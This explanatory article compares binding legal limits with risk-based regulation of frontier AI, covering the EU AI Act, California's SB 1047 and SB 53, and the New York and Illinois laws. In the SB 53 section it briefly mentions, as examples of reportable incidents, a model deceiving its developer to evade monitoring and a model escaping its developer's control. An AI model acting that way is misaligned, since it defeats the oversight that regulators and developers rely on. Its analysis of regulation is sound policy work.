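# Binding legal limits and risk-based regulation for powerful AI

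## What separates a binding limit from risk-based regulation?

Much of the current debate over regulating artificial intelligence (AI) concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments that want to reduce the dangers of these models can choose between two broad forms of rule. A binding limit is an enforceable rule that forbids an activity or a system, either outright or until a public authority approves it, whatever the developer thinks of the risk. Risk-based regulation generally leaves the activity lawful but imposes duties and supervision that increase with the assessed likelihood and severity of harm.

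Frontier models fit awkwardly into laws that regulate products by their use, because one model has thousands of uses. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) observed in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers increasingly look to regulate AI as a technology, not only in its particular applications. Such rules have to attach to some feature of the model itself. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A developer can calculate this in advance. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, since better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number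 of operations.

### Legal force and fixed limits

Public debate tends to confuse whether a rule has legal force with whether it sets a fixed limit or scales duties to risk. People who call for "binding rules" often mean a ban, and people who hear "risk-based" often think of voluntary guidance, but fixed limits and risk-based rules both exist in binding and voluntary forms.

| | Fixes a limit | Scales duties to risk |
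|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | The 2024 Seoul pledge to stop at a risk threshold | The US AI Risk Management Framework |
| **Legally binding** | The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring | The EU AI Act's "high risk" tier |

Under the Seoul pledge, which the UK government announced in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models and, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires a company to stop if it cannot keep the risks below thresholds defined beforehand, but no regulator can enforce this. The companies themselves define the thresholds, with outside advice, and assess whether a model stays under them.

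In a newer case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No law required the delay. His essay announcing it also asks for legislation, including a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic can end its own delay whenever it likes, but it could not lift a statutory block. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own belief about the risk, whereas a binding limit is meant to apply whatever the company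 believes.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed in January 2023, is voluntary and scaled to risk. Organisations using it map the risks of an AI system in its context, measure them, manage them and repeat the process. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, classes it as plain self-regulation. Companies also write their own frameworks. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as "a voluntary framework" and says that risk governance should be proportional. Three versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July 2026, faster than any legislature can revise a statute. That speed is useful when knowledge is changing fast, but it also makes it easier for a company to change a rule it finds inconvenient.

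The European Union's AI Act contains both binding limits and binding risk-based rules. It prohibits some uses, such as social scoring. It also creates a risk tier, a legal category that carries set duties. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must run a risk-management process and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Breaking either part of the Act is unlawful, so the serious policy dispute over powerful AI is mostly between two kinds of binding law.

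### Four kinds of limit

A ban forbids an activity and provides no way to get permission for it. For example, the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958, in effect set a zero tolerance for any food additive that research showed might cause cancer. A moratorium is a temporary ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A moratorium that lasts "until the technology is safe" can become a permanent ban if nobody ever agrees that it is.

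Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a regulator approves it. Kaminski notes that the United States has banned few technologies but licenses many, such as medicines. Licensing can look like risk-based regulation, since the regulator will usually want to see a risk assessment before deciding. But a product that needs a licence stays off the market if the evidence is poor or the regulator is undecided, whereas a company that certifies its own product can start selling it, and the regulator may object later. Kaminski called the conformity assessment in the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act licensing "ultra-lite" because providers of many high-risk systems would carry it out themselves.

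A numerical cap permits an activity up to a stated quantity and forbids it beyond that. The US Food and Drug Administration sets tolerance levels for hormones in beef, and a legislature could similarly cap the compute that any developer may use to train a model. A number in a statute is a cap only if exceeding it is illegal. If developers who train above 10²⁶ FLOP only have to file a report, for example, the figure marks the boundary of a risk tier.

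### Where risk-based regulation comes from

The concept of risk in these laws grew up alongside insurance and statistics. In its mathematical form, as Kaminski sets it out, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm the event would cause:

risk = probability × harm

An accident that has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year and would cost $100,000 has an expected cost of $10,000 a year. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance and a cost of $10 billion has the same expected cost. A regulator can check the first probability against past records, but the second is closer to a guess, and if the guess is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the expected cost will be too.

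Risk-based regulation became popular in Britain during the 1990s, when, Fry writes, policymakers were worried that excessive regulation was holding back industry. In 2005 an official review by Philip Hampton recommended it for all British regulators, and it later became a statutory duty. The legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, describe its starting point as "risks not rules". Regulators cannot enforce every rule in every firm, so they have always had to choose what to enforce, and a risk-based system makes that choice explicit. The regulator decides what it is trying to protect and how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores each firm on the dangers inherent in its business and how well its managers control them. Inspectors focus on the firms with high scores. Some systems have three grades, while the UK Financial Services Authority had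 fifteen.

Scores of this kind can look more scientific than they are. Black and Baldwin point out that there may be a good deal of hesitation behind a number, and that the level of risk a regulator will accept is often ultimately a political matter. In *Risk-based regulation*, Black (2010) examined the systems of eleven regulators in four countries and concluded that the approach requires regulators to take risks themselves. They must decide in advance which firms to watch less closely, and they will sometimes be wrong.

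British financial supervision was wrong on a large scale. Black and Baldwin were writing just after the banking crisis of 2007–9, when many people believed risk-based regulation had failed to protect the public from it. They still wanted regulators to use the method, but to combine it with other tools and keep adjusting it as firms and markets changed. They also acknowledged that some events are too rare to yield reliable probabilities, and that some uncertainties do not allow a probability at all. Adjustment cannot remove this difficulty. Fry argues that certain AI technologies involve uncertainties of the second kind. If frontier models do too, the multiplication above lacks a reliable probability, and a law that grades duties by the result relies on guesswork.

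### The tools of AI risk regulation

Kaminski uses "risk regulation" broadly enough to include bans. She sorts its tools by how they work. Precautionary measures keep a technology out of use until someone has shown it to be safe enough. They include bans, licences and "sandboxes", in which companies test a product under supervision with some protection from enforcement. In assessment and mitigation, developers study and reduce a system's risks through impact assessments, audits and testing. Post-market measures, such as monitoring, recalls and revocable licences, apply once a product is in use.

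She then compared five AI laws, bills and frameworks from the EU and the United States, and found that they relied overwhelmingly on assessment and mitigation. None contained a true licensing regime. She called the result risk regulation "lite" because companies would do much of the assessing themselves. Two of the five were bills that had not passed and a third was still a draft, so the comparison reflects the thinking of 2023 better than current law. But Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, still described risk regulation as the dominant approach to governing AI.

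Kaminski's main criticism is that risk regulation is usually based on the assumption that people will use the technology, and aims to fix it so that they can. She calls this approach "techno-correctionist," a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. It tends to leave out the question of whether to build or use the technology at all, as well as harms that are hard to count, such as a loss of dignity. She does not think governments should abandon risk regulation, and allows that it may suit AI well enough in many ways. But she objects that legislators have chosen one kind of regulatory tool without considering others.

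The timing of control is a separate matter. Control can come before harm occurs (*ex ante*), through approval and testing, or afterwards (*ex post*), through fines and lawsuits for damages. Kaminski and other scholars have favoured *ex ante* control for AI because an injured person may struggle to show how an opaque system caused the harm, or that its maker could have foreseen it. The drawbacks are that regulators have to anticipate failures not yet seen and victims may get no compensation. Licensing and compulsory impact assessment both operate *ex ante*, but under licensing a public authority decides whether the model is released, while under most impact assessments the developer decides.

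### Speed limits and due care

A country can control dangerous driving with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or with a duty to drive with due care. Legal theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard. In his economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by whether lawmakers settle what the law requires before people act or a court settles it afterwards. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone has to determine the right speed for the road. Standards take more work to use, because every driver has to estimate what a court would think, and the court then has to decide. When thousands of people face the same decision every day, settling it once with a rule usually takes less work overall.

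The two also go wrong in different ways. The speed limit prohibits driving at 60 on an empty, dry road at dawn, but permits 50 past a school in fog. Due care gives the right answer in both cases if the driver judges the conditions well. A driver who judges them badly learns of the mistake from a court, after the crash. Lawmakers can make the speed limit less crude by setting lower speeds near schools and in bad weather. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) explains that precision and timing are separate features of a law, and that a rule can be as detailed as lawmakers are willing to make it.

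A cap on training compute has the same weaknesses as a speed limit, since it would block a very large model that is harmless and allow a smaller one that is dangerous. A duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe has the same weaknesses as a duty to drive with due care, and they are worse for AI. Courts have learned what careful driving means from a vast number of accidents, most of which people survived. There are few frontier AI cases to learn from, and ruling that a developer was careless does little good if the harm is irreversible.

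Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the one between limits and graded duties, since both limits and graded duties can be written as either precise rules or vaguer standards. The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause "significant harm", a standard that somebody will have to interpret. Its high-risk tier contains some exact rules, such as a requirement to register systems in an EU database.

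Legislators can also move from principles to rules as they learn. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments begin by obliging frontier developers to follow high-level principles, closely overseeing their compliance and building up expertise, though it accepts that some requirements could already be rules. It gives three reasons: the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, and regulators know less than the companies do. These are good reasons not to write a detailed safety manual into law, but weaker reasons to leave out a limit, because the paper also assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and a principle gives a developer more room to act on those incentives than a prohibition does.

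The political debate began in 2023 with fairly strict proposals, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and in plans for licensing. It then shifted towards reporting, voluntary commitments and graded duties, with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later that year, the Seoul commitments and the EU AI Act in 2024, and California's SB 53 in 2025. Fixed limits became central again in 2026, with Amodei's essays on pacing the frontier, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and new bills, some of which would ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks).

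## How do risk-tiered laws treat the most powerful models?

The EU AI Act, the most comprehensive risk-tiered law, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are products people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A shorter part concerns general-purpose models, which companies use as components of those products. Frontier models come under both parts. The developer has duties because of the model itself, and anyone who builds a product on it may have further duties depending on the product's purpose.

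### The four categories of AI system

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sorts AI systems into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. The EU's AI Act mostly uses lists to assign systems to these categories. A hiring tool is high-risk because legislators put hiring on a list, not because someone estimated how likely that particular tool was to do harm. Most systems appear on no list. When the Act was first proposed, one estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

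Article 5 contains the prohibitions. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, these apply to practices and not to technologies. The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, hosts their text. They forbid:

- AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause significant harm
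- AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty, with similar effects
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
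- using biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by police in public places

The ban on live identification has exceptions that work more like licensing. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

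In 2026 the EU added two more prohibitions through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They ban AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, and both have applied since 2 December. Under the preamble, companies may still develop models with the technical ability to produce such images, but they may not sell a system intended to produce them, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly does so and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. In practice, the ban requires makers of general-purpose image generators to install good enough filters or face a very large fine.

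That fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to the independent guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, 7% is €1.4 billion.

Some of these bans matter for frontier developers. The European Commission advises that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, may need built-in safeguards against manipulating people or exploiting their weaknesses. But none of the ten bans concerns how capable a model is. A company can build a model that can automate AI research or help someone make a biological weapon without breaking any of them.

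The high-risk category has two lists. One covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The other, in Annex III of the Act, names uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system has to run a risk-management process, check the quality of its data, make the system keep logs and arrange for human oversight. The conformity assessment before sale checks that the system meets these requirements.

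Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk AI systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess the systems themselves. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, can choose to do the same only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they must bring in a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that existing product law requires. Any high-risk system must be assessed again if it is substantially modified.

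These duties do not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The only requirement for systems in the transparency category is disclosure. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are not talking to a human, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it as AI-generated.

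None of these categories depends on how powerful the underlying model is. A simple program that filters job applications is high-risk, while a far more capable model that writes software usually is not. This approach makes sense for preventing unfair hiring decisions, but it offers little protection against dangers that come from a model's own abilities.

### The separate track for general-purpose models

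The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, is serious enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole, and can spread through the many products that use the model.

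The law classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold after 29 days. The Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the official text of July 2026 still has the original number.

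The compute threshold determines which models get attention first, but crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it needs solid evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider if there are new reasons.

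The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the developer of such a model four additional duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- document serious incidents and report them promptly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
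- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack and theft

These are legal obligations, but very general ones. None of them sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop.

Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties it explains apply either way. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed.

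The Code is far more specific than the Act. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. The paper lists the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The Code also requires testing by outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. CSIS describes a heated dispute over this requirement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while the industry thought the requirement went beyond the Act.

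### What the Commission can stop

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluations. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Under *Article 93*, it can also have the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. All of these are "requests" under Article 93, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

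The Commission plans to start with technical discussions with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers if discussion is not enough. If a developer offers during these talks to fix a problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model is a real limit once it is used, because the developer's own opinion of the risk no longer decides whether the model stays on the market. But a developer needs no license or other approval to release a frontier model in Europe, and the model stays available until officials have gathered enough evidence to act. The power also covers only the European market, so it does not prevent a company from training and selling the same model in California. The Act is less clear about models that a company keeps for its own use. Its definition of a general-purpose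 model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the duty to mitigate systemic risk extends to risks from development.

| Part of the EU AI Act | What brings a product or model under it | Legal effect | Who decides before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Ten listed practices | Forbids the practice | Legislators already have, though a court or authority can approve some police uses |
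| High risk | Listed products and uses | Allows sale after a conformity assessment | Usually the provider, and outside bodies for some products |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems | Requires disclosure | The provider |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Requires evaluation, mitigation, reporting and security | The developer, though the Commission can intervene |

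The Act bans particular uses of AI outright, such as employers monitoring their workers' emotions, but it does not ban any capability of a frontier model in advance. Its rules for powerful models are almost entirely graded.

### SB 1047, the bill that went further

The US Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December 2026, and the states had acted instead. The first major attempt was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of compute to train, along with expensive modified versions of them.

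SB 1047 was much stricter than the part of the EU AI Act on general-purpose models. Developers would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely, known as the kill switch. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The bill also forbade developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass casualties or similar disasters. This last provision was a binding limit, but a vague one that developers would have had to interpret before applying it. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

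Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost without considering how people would use them. It would have applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, while exempting small models used in settings where mistakes are dangerous. Newsom wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

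Newsom's argument resembles the reasoning behind the EU's high-risk category. It works well for hiring or medical diagnosis, where the harm depends on how the system is used, but less well for the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The same model may help a terrorist design a weapon and help students with their chemistry homework, and a law based only on intended use would treat it as harmless. Newsom's point about small models is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how well training compute predicts how dangerous a model is.

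State legislators considered several ways to address the risks from cheap models and smaller developers. An early version of New York's bill covered cheap models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful model of this kind. But a company could have avoided the rule by using another technique, and legislators left it out of the final text. They also dropped a provision in a draft of California's next bill that would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required a new statute. The EU's power to designate individual models is more direct because it needs no new legislation.

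### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

A year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, it applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever people use them for, so Newsom had accepted a threshold based on size. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans and follow them. It drops the earlier bill's kill switch, its rules for companies that rent out computing power and its ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous.

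SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must write and publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a framework under the state laws sets out a developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it will reduce the risk, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to use or release the model. Whenever large frontier developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators.

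The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that the model commits with little human control, and a model escaping its developer's control. It leaves out discrimination, mass manipulation and environmental damage, which the EU's rules cover.

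SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incidents can include cases where no one is injured, such as when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

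A company can also face this penalty for breaking its own published framework. That gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, which is probably the law's most important effect. The obvious weakness is that the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, and the legislature then amended it to follow SB 53 closely. According to CSIS, the final text omits the limit on release, as well as the whistleblower protection and the duty to hire outside evaluators that appeared in earlier versions. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter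 than SB 53's, and large developers must tell the state who owns them.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copies much of SB 53, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify one large difference: developers must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. No other state requires this. Developers must also publish the audit reports, with sensitive parts removed, according to the sponsor's summary, the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

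New York's and Illinois's laws are both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
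| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers are unlikely to make separate models for separate states. That seems right for published frameworks, which a company only needs to write once. The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of turnover, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The gap narrows if a state brings one case over many violations, which the Future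 of Privacy Forum thinks the state laws may allow.

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also ten times the EU's, so the cluster in the earlier example would need 289 days to reach it. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one. All three came out in 2025, so the list probably omits newer models whose developers do not disclose their training compute. Even so, the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk, and they apply to less extreme harms.

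According to CSIS, these bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions on the way through the legislature, and each weakened bill became a model for the next. After SB 53 passed with disclosure as its main requirement, New York's legislators quickly moved towards the same text. Illinois went against this trend by keeping its audits, but did not restore any limit on releasing a dangerous model.

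### Legal criticism of the tiers

One criticism of the EU AI Act is that its categories are set in advance. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a study of Article 5, takes up an argument by the legal scholars De Gregorio and Dunn and calls the Act a "top-down approach to risk", because legislators assessed the risks themselves instead of leaving this to the people involved in each case. Such a law can be wrong about individual products, since it treats a badly made hiring tool and a careful one as equally risky. It can also fall behind. Apps that produce fake nude images were already in wide use when the first bans took effect in February 2025, but the ban on them came almost two years later.

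Defenders can reply that a list gives companies certainty. A business that sells hiring software knows that it has duties and does not have to guess how a regulator will score it. The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can also amend it without a new law, though adding a prohibition requires legislation. The Commission reviewed both the high-risk uses and the prohibitions in 2026, but acknowledged that it could conclude little because so much of the Act did not yet apply.

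The charge of rigidity is less convincing for frontier models, since the Commission can move individual models into the systemic-risk class and can raise or lower the threshold. Critics could make almost the opposite complaint about the rules for these models, that they leave too much to the developer's judgement.

The critics' second objection is to self-assessment. Kaminski's criticism of it in the draft Act still applies, since the final version kept internal assessment for most Annex III uses. Frontier developers likewise test their own models and decide what the results mean. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with bioterrorism. SaferAI separately rated companies on the maturity of their risk management, and the best scored 34%. Both groups favour stricter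 regulation, and companies have revised their practices since, but the results suggest that a legal duty to assess risk does not guarantee a competent assessment.

There are still practical reasons to rely on companies, since developers know their models better than outsiders do and there are few qualified assessors. Under Article 43, the Commission can require outside assessment for more high-risk systems, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. For frontier models, the Commission can also run its own evaluation if it doesn't trust the developer's. Illinois uses audits to check on companies, but only for compliance with the law. This mostly means checking whether the developer wrote a proper framework and followed it, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

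The most serious criticism of these laws as applied to powerful AI is that they leave open how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges or by what measure. The Code of Practice and the state laws have developers define their own risk thresholds. Black and Baldwin observe that an acceptable level of risk is often a political choice. This applies especially here, because a company that sets the level for a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people makes that choice on the public's behalf and keeps the profits from release.

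The usual defence of letting developers set their own thresholds is that nobody yet knows how to write better ones. A limit on the probability of disaster would be impossible to check, and a more technical limit might be out of date within months. European legislators left the details to a code for this reason. Published thresholds at least give outsiders something to criticise and let regulators compare companies. But these are not reasons to give the developer the final decision, since a public authority could make the same uncertain judgement.

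Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at discovering security flaws in software, so in April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. CSIS comments that no authority could have forced this restriction, and that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began four months later, would now allow it to keep such a model off the European market. No state law contains a similar power. In California, a company that considered the risk acceptable could have released the model to everyone if its published framework permitted it.

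## Why might powerful AI need fixed limits?

California's SB 53 lets a developer judge whether its own model is safe enough to release, and the EU can intervene only once officials have found a serious problem. Supporters of binding limits think the most powerful models need limits set in advance, for five main reasons: nobody knows how likely a disaster is, nobody could undo one, no company could pay for one, cautious developers can lose out to competitors, and developers may be unable to test the systems that matter most. These arguments are independent and support different kinds of rule.

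### An unknown probability

Risk-based regulation needs at least a rough idea of how likely a harm is. Suppose that a type of AI system could cause a disaster that kills a billion people, and that serious estimates of the chance of this in any one year range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected number of deaths a year then lies somewhere between these two figures:

1 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

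1 billion × 1/100 = 10,000,000

A regulator can't confidently assign an AI system to a risk tier if estimates of the deaths it could cause range from a thousand to ten million a year. Governments use ordinary safety rules for many hazards that kill a thousand people a year, while ten million deaths would be about a sixth of the world's annual deaths.

Averaging the estimates doesn't help much. If a regulator gives the low estimate a 99% chance of being right and the high one a 1% chance, the average is about 101,000 deaths a year. If the high estimate gets a 10% chance instead, the average is about a million. Almost all of the average comes from the high estimate, so the result depends on the probability the regulator gives that estimate, which can't be determined from past records.

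Fry puts the catastrophic harms of frontier models among the "unknown unknowns", where both the harm and its likelihood are unclear. Food safety has much better evidence, yet Fry notes that France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK scored its risks very differently under the same EU rules.

Critics reply that this kind of reasoning could justify almost any law. Broughel compares it to "Pascal's mugging" in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. In the same way, someone who describes a large enough catastrophe can make any precaution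 look worthwhile.

Broughel adds that precautions can also harm people. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation of genetically modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years, and many people in poor countries died as a result. He concludes that no option is safe, and that regulators should compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting.

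The comparison with Pascal's mugging works well against arguments that rely on a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. It is less convincing when the chance is one in a hundred, which is a far higher risk of death than people accept when they board a plane. So the dispute depends on how likely the disaster is. Broughel wants advocates of regulation to demonstrate the problem empirically and prove that their solution would work. That standard is reasonable for a hazard that has already injured people, but very hard to meet for a disaster that has never happened.

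Another response is to look for better evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers treat disagreement among experts as a reason to produce evidence faster. But AI is also advancing quickly. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

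Legislators can put a model in the top risk tier without knowing the probability of disaster, as the EU does with its compute threshold. But the developer then has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and checking whether it has done so requires some idea of the probability. Uncertainty mainly makes the burden of proof more important, because if neither side can prove its case, the side that bears the burden loses. Under licensing, the developer bears it.

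### Harm that nobody can undo

*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, measures a risk on three scales: how much of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people, and how long the world would take to return to normal. An existential risk is at the maximum on all three. People would recover from a stock market crash caused by AI, even one that affected most of the world, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of control over their future.

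People have often made technology safer by learning from accidents. Investigators work out what went wrong, engineers change the design, and regulators change the rules. This method depends on most accidents being small enough to survive. It would not work if the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system left nobody alive to make those changes.

The risk of irreversible harm can make it worth waiting, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that AI will bring the same benefit every year for 50 years unless a disaster ends it. Waiting one year loses one year of benefits. Going ahead at once with a 4% chance of disaster loses, on average, 4% of 50 years, or two years of benefits. If waiting that year would remove the danger, it is better to wait whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%. Counting the people who would die in the disaster lowers this threshold. The threshold rises if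 the delay removes only part of the danger, and if nobody learns anything during the delay, there is no reason to wait.

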